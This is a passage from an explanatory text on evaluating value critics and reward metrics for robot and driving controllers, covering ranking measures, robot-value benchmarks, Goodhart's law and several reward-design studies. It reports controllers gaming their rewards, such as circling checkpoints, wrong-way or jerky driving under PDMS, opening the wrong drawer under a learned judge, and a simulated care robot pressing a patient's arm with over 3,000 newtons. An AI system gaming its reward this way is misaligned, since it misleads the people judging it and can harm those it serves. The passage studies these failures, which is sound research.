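Kendall's τₐ runs from −1 to 1, and a critic that gives every action the same value scores 0. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τₐ) / 2.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when each case is a success or a failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Some studies use *Spearman's correlation*, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks.

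The table compares two invented critics, E and F, at a junction with four options.

| Action | True value | E's prediction | F's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Straight on | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Back | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Value lost by taking the top choice | | 0.3 | 0 |

Critics E and F each reverse one of the six pairs, so they get the same ranking scores. But E reverses the two best actions, which sends the robot the wrong way, while F's mistake never affects which action is chosen. A tester who wants to know how well a critic works for choosing actions should therefore also report how much value is lost by taking its top-ranked action instead of the best one.

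### Runs, moments and actions

Testers use these measures to rank whole runs, moments within one run, or actions available in the same state. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A critic that outputs only the elapsed time puts the moments of every successful run in perfect order, and a critic that only recognises difficult starting positions can rank most successful runs above failed ones, but neither can choose between actions available in the same state.

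The reason is that a Q-value has two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The *advantage* A is how much better action a is than the controller's usual behaviour in that state. V(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but it often accounts for most of the variation in Q. Suppose the standard deviation across states is 0.3 for V, and the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.02. A critic that predicts V perfectly and ignores the action then has an explained variance of 0.996, but it cannot rank actions. The PPO critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested were also poor at comparing reasoning steps.

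Testing the order of actions directly takes many rollouts. If two actions each succeed about half the time and their success rates differ by 0.05, a tester needs about 800 rollouts of each for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

### Ranking whole runs

RBM-EVAL-OOD is a benchmark for models that score videos of robots against a written instruction. Its 976 runs come from six datasets with different robots, camera positions and tasks, and include failed, mediocre and successful attempts. A model's score is Kendall's tau between its ranking of the runs and their true ranking by quality, averaged over the datasets. The benchmark's creators also built Robometer, a model that learns from progress labels and from comparisons between runs.

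*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without such comparisons. The model learns to predict, at each moment, how many seconds are left until the task is complete, using timestamps from over 7,000 hours of recordings. The larger version scored a tau of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for Robometer and 0.292 for a version of Robometer that learned only from progress labels. Without ties, a tau of 0.704 would mean that 85% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.655 would mean 83%.

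RynnValue's lead over the full Robometer comes from one dataset, where it scored a perfect 1.000 and Robometer scored 0.653. On the other five, RynnValue averaged 0.645 and Robometer 0.656. The results are good evidence that timestamps can replace human comparisons, but weak evidence that they work better.

Training details mattered more than model size. Huang and colleagues showed the model frames in shuffled order and at irregular intervals, so that it could not infer the remaining time from a frame's place in the sequence. The score fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. A model can evidently learn to predict progress from a frame's position while learning little about the task.

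### Ranking moments when a run goes wrong

A good score for whole runs doesn't show whether the values fall when the robot undoes its own work. Liu and colleagues test this in RoboValue, which covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots (15 simulated and 20 real) and 2,792 test runs. The models score progress towards an instruction, not the expected return of a particular controller, so the tests concern the order and direction of scores and not value error. Five of the measures are:

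- **Outcome.** The share of pairs in which a successful run ends with a higher score than a failed run of the same task. This is AUROC, except that a tie counts as a miss.
- **Progress.** Spearman's correlation between score and time in a successful run.
- **Reversal.** The video of a successful run plays forwards and then backwards, and the scores should rise and then fall. A model that outputs elapsed time would score 100 for progress and 0 for reversal.
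- **Recurring scenes.** The progress measure again, but in long runs that return to scenes that look alike.
- **Recovery.** The robot makes an error and then ignores it, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. A model passes only if its scores move in the right direction at every stage.

The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for the usual robots and scenes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon are general-purpose models. Flora grades partly completed tasks, and TOPReward measures how likely a language model is to reply that the task is complete. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 estimates progress and is the only one given a demonstration of each task.

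| Model | Outcome | Progress | Reversal | Recurring scenes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 |
| RynnValue-8B | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.1 | −24.7 | 26.6 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 |
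| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 86.4 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |

Flora ranks first overall among models without demonstrations, scoring 52.95 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 48.33. Robometer and RynnValue nearly tie on outcome, which fits their close results on RBM-EVAL-OOD. However, Robometer does better when scenes recur.

TOPReward's results show how misleading the progress score can be. The reversal score averages a forward half and a backward half. If the forward half scored like ordinary playback, the backward half had a correlation of about −0.43, so TOPReward's scores tended to rise while the robot appeared to undo its work. In that case, its 90.7 for recurring scenes is doubtful evidence of memory, because a score that rises with time would also do well there.

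Recovery is difficult for every model. If scores moved up or down at random, a model would pass about 25% of the runs in which the robot ignores its error and 12.5% of the others, for an average of 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 23% of the runs with an ignored error. Its score rose after 89% of successful repairs but fell after only 48% of failed ones. For Flora, the figures were 89% and 42%. This pattern would appear if scores rose after most repair attempts, whether or not they worked.

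The models were also poor at locating the start of an error. The best model without demonstrations, Flora, was off by 25% of the run's length on average. If errors began at uniformly random times, always guessing the middle of the run would do equally well.

Some models ranked outcomes well even though their scores barely depended on the instruction. Liu and colleagues kept each video fixed and changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave the correct instruction a higher score than all four altered ones in only 1% of successful runs, and ties were common. Flora did so in 70% of runs.

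They also tested changing the robot and the scene separately, without retraining. In the last two rows, ProcVLM had trained on one demonstration of each task in the usual scene.

| Model and measure | Usual conditions | New robot | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, outcome | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, recurring scenes | 89.8 | 78.0 | 88.7 |
| Flora, outcome | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
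| Flora, recurring scenes | 90.5 | 81.9 | 93.7 |
| ProcVLM, outcome | 83.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| ProcVLM, progress | 91.4 | 86.4 | 77.8 |

A new robot barely affected how GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora ranked outcomes but made them worse at tracking completed work. A new scene did more harm to ProcVLM, perhaps because it had learned how the scene looked in its single demonstration. Averaging the results over both shifts would have hidden this difference.

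### Choosing a critic for a real robot

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to choose actions on a robot that inserts a marker into a holder, places a nut on a peg and routes a cable. A controller trained by imitation proposes several short sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q-value. The researchers wanted to know whether they could identify the best critic from recorded data before running it on the robot.

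The researchers first checked whether the critic's values near the end of an episode distinguished successes from failures. Between 125,000 and 150,000 training updates, one critic's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on one set of held-out episodes and from 0.910 to 0.862 on another, while it rose to 1.000 on the training data. The researchers kept the earlier version, although the held-out confidence intervals overlapped and the training AUROC favored the later one.

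Even the 0.943 is weak evidence of how well the critic chooses actions, because it measures state values, which are the same for every proposed action. The researchers therefore also scored the proposed actions and checked whether the highest Q-value predicted the episode's outcome. This is closer to what the critic does on the robot, but the robot had never carried out the alternative proposals. Every label came from the recorded actions, so a critic could improve its AUROC just by telling easy states from hard ones.

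Pooling data can inflate AUROC in a similar way. Suppose one set of 50 episodes has a 90% success rate and another set of 50 has a 20% success rate. A critic that assigns one value to every episode in the first set and a lower value to every episode in the second has an AUROC of 0.5 within each set but 0.85 on the two combined. Ankile and colleagues examined their sets separately for this reason.

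The checks also supported different training lengths. Extending a later critic's training from 150,000 to 475,000 updates raised its average initial value on 23 successful episodes from 0.004 to 0.082, a sign that the reward at the end of an episode was reaching the value estimates at the start. But the AUROC of its highest-scoring proposals fell from 0.596 to 0.514. The 95% interval for that change ran from −0.254 to 0.085, so 50 episodes were too few to show whether the drop was real.

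Fitted Q-evaluation did no better on close comparisons. Across 16 earlier controllers for the marker task, its estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with success on the robot. Within the three families of controllers, the correlations were −0.37, 0.43 and 1.00, the last from only four controllers. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave higher estimates to critic-chosen actions in several cases where the robot tests were nearly tied.

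For the nut task, one candidate critic ranked highly by the AUROC of its proposals but lowest by fitted Q-evaluation. The researchers tested three candidates on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts, though the true success rates of any two could still differ by up to about 18 percentage points. In the end, the researchers used the offline checks only to flag critics that were getting worse, and measured performance on the robot.

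Choosing actions with the critic helped little in early rounds of training and more in later ones, mostly during the precise insertion. The full system finished 10 to 34 percentage points above an imitation-only baseline, but it also collected its data differently, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the critic. In older simulated experiments, where the critic's effect can be isolated, success on one task was 89.5% with one proposed action, 92.0% with 32 and 91.6% with 128.

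### From better values to better control

The case for improving a critic in order to improve a controller depends on four premises:

1. A more accurate critic puts the actions in each state in a better order.
2. The order is still right in the states the controller reaches and for the actions it considers there.
3. The controller acts on that order.
4. Acting on it raises the task reward.

If the critic gives the exact values of the current controller everywhere, theory guarantees the conclusion in a weak form. A new controller that takes the highest-valued action in every state will do at least as well as the old one. If instead every prediction is within ε of the true value, the new controller's expected return can be lower, but by no more than:

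2ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, twice the entire range of values in parcel delivery. It also requires the error to be small for every state and action, including those missing from the data. So for a realistic critic, each premise needs separate evidence.

At the junction, the more accurate critic chose the wrong action, which is a counterexample to the claim that more accurate values order actions better. Improving another property of the critic, such as its stability, doesn't guarantee a better controller either. Bu and colleagues found that layer normalisation prevented divergence but was associated with lower returns early in training.

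### High reward with a poor ranking

Fu, Wu and Boulet asked in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (2022) whether the best controllers had the best critics. They trained four offline methods on nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping. In each test state, they collected actions from all four controllers, added noise, and had each critic rank the actions. The reference ranking came from a nearly optimal agent that had learned by interaction.

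All 36 average rank correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.16. On one dataset of a running robot, the method COMBO produced the best controller, although its critic had a correlation of 0.01. TD3+BC had a critic with a higher correlation, 0.13, but produced a worse controller.

The study also compared the controllers' choices with those of a fifth controller, which imitated the data. COMBO's controller chose the best of the five actions in 41% of states and the worst in 33%, compared with 20% each by chance. A controller can apparently earn a high return in this task despite many poor choices, as long as it makes enough good ones. In the harder walking task, Fu and colleagues attribute COMBO's lower scores to bad actions that ended episodes early.

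These results show that a high return doesn't require a high score on this ranking test. They are weaker evidence that accuracy is unimportant, because no critic ranked the actions well and accuracy varied little between critics. The reference was also another agent's critic, which may have been wrong in unfamiliar states and which estimated the best possible values, not those of the critics' own controllers. Noise around similar actions also produces many small gaps in value, where a wrong order matters little.

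### How the controller uses its values

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier study for relying on a narrow set of simple tasks. They did 15,488 runs across eight environments, including mazes and robot arms, using methods that finish training the critic before starting on the controller. This let them vary the amount of data for each separately and train different controllers from the same critic.

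One way to train the controller is to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. Another is to adjust the controller's actions in the direction that raises the Q-value, with a penalty for moving away from the data. On a simulated walking task, with the same critic, the first method scored 99 and the second 191. Across the study, the choice between such methods often mattered more than how the critic had learned. The exception was a large maze with rare rewards, where learning good values was difficult.

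Park and colleagues then measured how far each controller's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those used in training, others from the same dataset, and those the controller reached during tests. When training continued by interaction, in many environments the errors fell only in the states reached during tests, and errors in those states predicted performance best. The controllers may therefore have learned nearly all they could about familiar states and still been limited by their errors in unfamiliar ones.

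That conclusion needs some caution, because an action can differ from the expert's and be just as good. The cause may also run the other way, since a controller that fails more often will reach stranger states and make larger errors there. More direct evidence comes from a change that the researchers made during testing. They kept the critic fixed and shifted each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value:

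new action = action + β × (gradient of Q with respect to the action)

This improved performance in many tasks, so the critics contained useful information that the controllers had not been using. In these cases, the weak premise was that the controller chooses the actions its critic ranks highest.

### When a search exploits the critic

A controller that follows its critic more closely is also more exposed to the critic's errors. Suppose a robot has ten familiar actions, each with a true value of 0.6, and the critic's errors for them have a standard deviation of 0.02. It also has ten unfamiliar actions, each with a true value of 0.2, for which the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest Q-value averages 0.63 among the familiar actions and 0.82 among the unfamiliar ones. A search over all twenty will therefore usually pick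 an unfamiliar action, which has a higher Q-value than any familiar action but a true value of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues observed this effect in robot manipulation tasks (*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A flow policy is a controller that refines random noise into an action over several steps. The researchers trained one by imitation and used a separate critic to steer the refinement towards higher values.

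They compared several ways of doing so. *Best-of-N* generates N finished actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value, which keeps the choice close to the recorded behaviour. Another method follows the critic's gradient at each partially refined action, although the critic was trained only on finished ones. Averaged over 20 tasks, the gradient method reached higher Q-values than best-of-N but performed poorly in the environment. Its actions were also the furthest from those in the dataset.

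Zhou and colleagues' own method estimates what the finished action will be and takes the gradient at that estimate. It performed well and reached Q-values close to those of best-of-N with far less computation. Giving the critic more influence greatly improved performance in most environments, but too much influence could reduce it by pushing actions outside the range of the data. The Q-values alone would not have been enough to identify the point at which more optimisation stopped helping.

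The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence that better critics help. Critics trained on half or a quarter of the data gave worse results on some tasks, even though the imitation controller was unchanged. Replacing the standard critic with one trained by a stronger method improved average performance over 20 tasks. The researchers inferred the critics' quality from how they were trained, so these comparisons don't show how much performance changes with a given change in value error.

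The study supports Park and colleagues' main finding on different tasks, because the methods in its main comparison all used the same critic but produced widely varying results. It doesn't repeat their measurements of errors in unfamiliar states. Huang and colleagues' results on real robots also support using values to choose actions. Success rose from 67.5% to 80.0% when their model selected among a fixed controller's proposals.

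### When the number itself matters

Order is enough when the robot has to pick one of several actions in the same state and the critic scores them all. It is also enough for keeping the best tenth of a set of recorded runs as training data. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves both choices the same. Other uses depend on the number:

| Use | What the critic has to get right |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in one state | Which action is best |
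| Select the best recorded runs | The order of the runs |
| Give up or call for help | Whether the value is above a fixed threshold |
| Decide how many attempts to make | The chance of success |
| Compare plans with random outcomes | The size of the differences between values |
| Monitor a run | When the value falls, and how far |

A critic that adds 0.4 to every true value still ranks actions perfectly, but it can stop the robot from calling for help. Suppose, as before, that the robot calls when the predicted value is below 0.5. In the side corridor the true value is 0.2, but this critic predicts 0.6, so the robot never calls. The added 0.4 doesn't cancel because the threshold is set outside the critic. It would cancel if the critic also scored calling for help as an action and overestimated its value by the same amount.

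A critic that halves every probability also preserves the order of the actions, but it can make a program plan too many attempts. In the earlier example, where the chance of success is 20%, the critic would estimate 10%, and the program would plan 44 attempts instead of 21.

When plans have random outcomes, a critic can rank every outcome correctly and still lead a planner to choose the wrong plan. For example, one route leads to a door that is open half the time, with a value of 1 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. Another route has a guaranteed value of 0.6, which is better than the first route's average of 0.5. A critic that squares every value still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a planner that averages the squared values would give the first route 0.5 and the second 0.36, and would wrongly choose the first.

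Monitoring requires the values to fall when something goes wrong, and RoboValue's models did worst at this. If an alarm uses one threshold for all tasks, a given value must also mean the same thing on each task. The outcome measure doesn't test this, because it compares only runs of the same task. A model could score 100 on it while giving successful runs a value of 0.3 on one task and failed runs 0.7 on another.

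## When the evaluation metric is the one the reward was designed to match

A controller that acts on accurate value estimates usually earns more reward. That makes it a better controller only if the reward measures what people want from it, and scoring the controller by the same reward cannot show whether it does.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing reward functions with language models, separates the reward a controller learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges the result. The designer wants the reward function R that maximises:

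the expected value of F(the controller that training on R produces)

Here F is the fitness. In practice, the reward and the reported score can be related in four ways:

| Relation | Example | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The reward equals the metric | A driving controller trains on a benchmark's score and then reports that score | Training raised the score |
| The reward approximates the metric | The reward uses the benchmark's components with other weights | Training on a related quantity raised the score |
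| One learned judge supplies both | A vision model scores videos in training and again in the test | The judge gives the new behaviour higher marks |
| The controller's own critic supplies the score | A robot's predicted return is the reported result | The critic predicts more reward |

Getting from a higher score to a better controller takes an argument:

1. The score rose.
2. Among earlier controllers, a higher score went with better behaviour.
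3. It still does among controllers trained to raise the score.
4. So the controller improved.

Evaluations often give evidence for the first two premises and assume the third. But training changes the behaviour that the metric measures, so the metric is also subject to distribution shift.

### Goodhart's law

The failure of the third premise is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

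Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds a point for every hallway checkpoint the robot passes, to reward progress. A delivery also earns one point but takes two minutes, while passing a checkpoint takes one minute. A shift lasts an hour.

| Stage of training | Deliveries | Checkpoints passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (the robot stands still) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| End | 0 | 60 | 60 |

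At first, reward and deliveries rise together, because a robot that starts moving reaches more checkpoints and makes more deliveries. Once the robot is busy for the whole hour, it can increase its reward only by giving up deliveries for checkpoints, which yield twice as much reward per minute, so it ends up driving in circles.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a controller's expected return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. The frequencies that controllers can achieve form a convex shape with flat faces. Training on an imperfect proxy reward moves the controller through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true return almost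 always rises at first. When the path hits a face, which in the robot's case is the sixty-minute limit, it has to turn, and along the face the proxy can keep rising while the true return falls.

They also measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and used blends of the two as proxies, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return fell below an earlier peak. That figure includes drops of any size, and the rewards were random, so it doesn't estimate how often a designer's reward will fail. It does show that the third premise can be false even when the environment isn't unusual, but often holds.

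### When the metric is the goal

In a game, it is good for the reward and the metric to match. The aim of Go is to win, so a Go program should train to win and testers should count its wins. Rewarding captured stones would only allow the program to earn more reward without winning more games.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that for driving, too, the true reward should add up to the main performance metric where possible. If the two differ and researchers report only the metric, readers can't tell whether a bad result came from a learning method that failed to maximise the reward or from a reward that encouraged the wrong thing.

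Evaluating a controller on the metric its reward was designed to match is sound when that metric is the actual goal, but the test conditions still matter. KataGo was trained to win at Go and won almost all its games until an adversary led it into positions that its usual opponents never created.

Any single score for driving is a proxy, because driving has no equivalent of the final result in Go. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car, and the weight given to each depends on whose interests count.

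### A driving score as the training target

NAVSIM is a benchmark for driving controllers, which the field calls planners. The planner receives a recorded traffic scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the path while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The score, PDMS, combines five components, each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

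An at-fault collision with another road user or a departure from the road sets the whole score to zero. A plan that passes every check and gets 0.8 for progress has a total score of (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.917. NAVSIM also measures whether the car drives in the right direction for its lane, but gives this a weight of zero.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared planners before and after optimisation. The planners in the next table were trained first to imitate human driving and then by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS itself as the reward. Qwen-Drive's reward approximated PDMS, with weights of 6, 4 and 2 and a bonus for staying near the recorded human path. Heading jitter measures how unevenly a planned path turns, and is zero for a straight line or a steady curve.

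| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Planned heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive's gain reflects some real improvement in driving. On a set of harder scenes, the 2B version left the road less often, raising its road component from 0.827 to 0.907. But it also drove in the wrong direction more often and planned much rougher paths, neither of which lowers PDMS directly. For Qwen-Drive, the fall in direction compliance was too small to distinguish from chance.

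NoRD improved on the score and on most of the other measurements, so training on a metric does not always damage what the metric leaves out. It started from a weaker planner, which had more room to improve. It also picks its paths from a fixed set derived from human driving, which may have kept it from planning strange ones, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Even NoRD's component scores need careful interpretation. Its progress score rose by 0.091, although its planned paths became slower and shorter. NAVSIM gives zero progress to any plan that fails the collision or road check, and the share of plans passing both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Average progress among the plans that passed barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847, so NAVSIM counted part of NoRD's safety improvement as progress.

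### Omission, thresholds and execution

Zhu and colleagues trace the mismatch to three places where the scoring process loses information, the first of which is omission. They took paths that followed the correct route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept only the pairs in which the original and shifted paths both passed the collision and road checks, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted paths travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the lane's direction, but their average score differed from that of the original paths by only 0.000019.

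The researchers matched the pairs on everything PDMS counts, so the scores had to be nearly equal. The existence of such pairs is still useful to know, because it shows that the other checks don't incidentally catch wrong-way driving. The average gap in score would have been 0.278 if direction had a weight of 5, and 0.797 if it were a multiplier.

A planner can exploit the same omission without further training. TOAD searches for paths with a high predicted PDMS while it drives. On the harder scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the path with the highest prediction by 0.008 but lowered direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. In a version of TOAD built for NAVSIM's newer score, which includes direction, search raised compliance slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that adding the missing component solves the problem.

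Thresholds also lose information about how smoothly the car drives. A plan gets full marks for comfort if the car's motion stays within six limits, so rougher driving within those limits does not lower the score. Planners failed this check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations.

The researchers found the same gap on nuPlan, a benchmark in which the planner drives for 15 seconds and keeps updating its path. They trained the Plan-R1 planner by reinforcement learning, using a variant of the benchmark's score as the reward. This raised its score from 0.855 to 0.889 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when they reacted to it. The average peak in longitudinal jerk, the rate at which forward acceleration changes, also rose, from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³ in the first setting and from 0.845 to 1.051 m/s³ in the second. Almost every drive still passed the comfort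 check, and the planned paths became smoother. Neither the comfort threshold nor the jerk figure shows whether passengers would notice the extra jerk.

The third loss occurs in execution. NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car rather than the planned path. The car's steering and speed controller, a linear quadratic regulator, tracks that path and smooths out some of its roughness. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak in planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the car's actual forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

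Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by smoothing the planned paths of DiffusionDrive v2, another optimised planner. This removed 70–74% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01, so training on PDMS gives almost no reward for planning smoothly. Making comfort a continuous score didn't help much. DiffusionDrive v2 kept at least 65% of its lead over its predecessor under every version of the score they tried, because the tracker removed much of the roughness before scoring.

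### Gains that reverse when the car drives on

A rough plan might be harmless if a tracker always corrects it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the planners in the WorldEngine simulator, where they received new camera images and replanned every half second for four seconds. In one setting, the regulator tracked each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The first plan in each scene was the same in both settings. The table gives the change in PDMS after optimisation, over 288 scenes per planner.

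| Planner | Change with tracking | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

The same training greatly improved the first three planners in one setting and made them much worse in the other. Qwen-Drive's road departures fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

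The difference builds up through replanning. When the researchers executed only Qwen-Drive's first plan, switching from tracking to playback lowered the optimised planner's score by just 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of its plans predicted that the car would slow down in the next half second. But half a second later, the new plan usually set a higher speed for that moment than the old one had. All seven updates revised the speed upwards in 196 scenes for the optimised planner, and in one scene for the planner that had only imitated people. In one example, the car sped up from about 5 to 17 m/s and left the road.

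Real cars also have controllers that track a plan, so the results in the tracking column may be closer to actual driving than those from playback. The reversal shows that these planners' gains come from the planner and tracker together, so anyone who installed the planner in a car with a different tracker would have to test it again. It doesn't show that the planners are worse on the road. The scenes were also short and came from cases where another planner had failed, and the other vehicles did not react.

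### One judge for training and testing

A learned judge adds its own errors to those of the metric. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, one of the video-scoring models that RoboValue tests. They used the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer doesn't receive, to count successes and *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one. For comparison, they trained the same initial controller on the simulator's measure of task completion.

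| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +0.137 |
| Task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |

By Robometer score, the first controller improved more than twice as much as the second, but it succeeded no more often and opened the wrong drawer far more often.

Two common checks, task success and overall AUROC, would have missed this. Task success rose, and Robometer separated the initial controller's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance. The overall figure stayed high because wrong-object failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and most of the others were clumsy attempts that Robometer easily distinguished from successes.

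Luo and colleagues explain the growth of these failures with a standard result. If training maximises the score but penalises departures from the initial controller's behaviour, then in the ideal case:

new frequency of a run ∝ old frequency × e^(score / β)

When the penalty is strong (a large β), an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs, so both outcomes should become more common and clumsy failures less common. As a rough illustration, if every run got the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-object failures can increase even if Robometer scores the wrong drawer no higher than the right one, as long as it scores the wrong drawer above a failed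 attempt at any drawer.

The formula needs only runs from the initial controller, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood near a decoy. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. After training, they rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule's prediction was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of the nine predictions before training.

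The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of 120 trials with the initial controller, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

One repair worked in both simulation and the physical tests. After each simulated run, the researchers returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place, re-rendered the video and scored the new version with Robometer. Wrong-object failures then scored below the average for all runs. The repair needs no labels because it resets every object the instruction leaves out, even those nobody expected the robot to disturb. Predicting the failure before training requires labels, and a tester who never considered the upper drawer would have none for it.

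### High-reward gaits and human ratings

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers trained controllers on reward functions written by language models, then scored the controllers with each benchmark's own reference reward. On HumanoidBench, which uses simulated humanoids, nine of 67 learned controllers earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Two of the paper's authors watched the videos and rated all nine as unnatural, giving none more than 2 out of 5.

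This alone is weak evidence against the reward. The two raters were not independent of the project, and 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were zero. Controllers with low rewards therefore looked unnatural too, so the ratings don't show that optimisation made the gaits worse. Two hand-written controllers provide better evidence that the reward is a poor measure of walking or crawling. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned rewards comparable to those of the learned controllers.

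On another benchmark, a simulated care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It is reasonable to question whether a robot has to move like a person, but that objection is weaker here.

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) reports a similar split with outside raters. The controller TD-MPC2 rolled up the stairs, yet it earned a higher return than its rival because it moved forward faster. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), raters judged some movements human-like even when they thought the controller had failed the task. Ratings of style and measures of success therefore can't replace each other.

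People can also misjudge success from video. In the reward-design study, human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only at 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Contact force and forward speed are hard to see, so rater error probably explains some of the disagreement.

### A critic that marks its own work

In the fourth case, the tester doesn't measure any reward. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, trained a robot to play draughts while adjusting its facial expression and the difficulty of the game to the player's mood. They had only 232 recorded steps from five people, with the robot choosing its actions at random, and no further games, so they evaluated six offline learning methods by the average value each method's critic predicted at the start of a game.

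A high predicted value does not prove that a controller performs well. Robots A and B both deliver 20% of parcels from the side corridor, but A's critic would give it a score of 0.25 and B's a score of 0.95. Chu and colleagues therefore compare the predictions with the average recorded return, −1.36, and treat the difference as error. Across many training settings, conservative Q-learning came closest, with an average prediction of −0.39. Two other methods averaged 0.32 and 0.39, and neural fitted Q iteration averaged 29.75.

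This comparison replaces one problem with another, because −1.36 is the return of a robot that acts at random, and a robot that had learned to play well should earn more. If the trained robot's true return were 0.32, a perfectly accurate critic would have an error of 1.68 by this measure, and a method would look best if its critic predicted little improvement over random play. The measure can only identify impossible values, such as the 323.68 that one setting of neural fitted Q iteration predicted when the largest possible return was 100.

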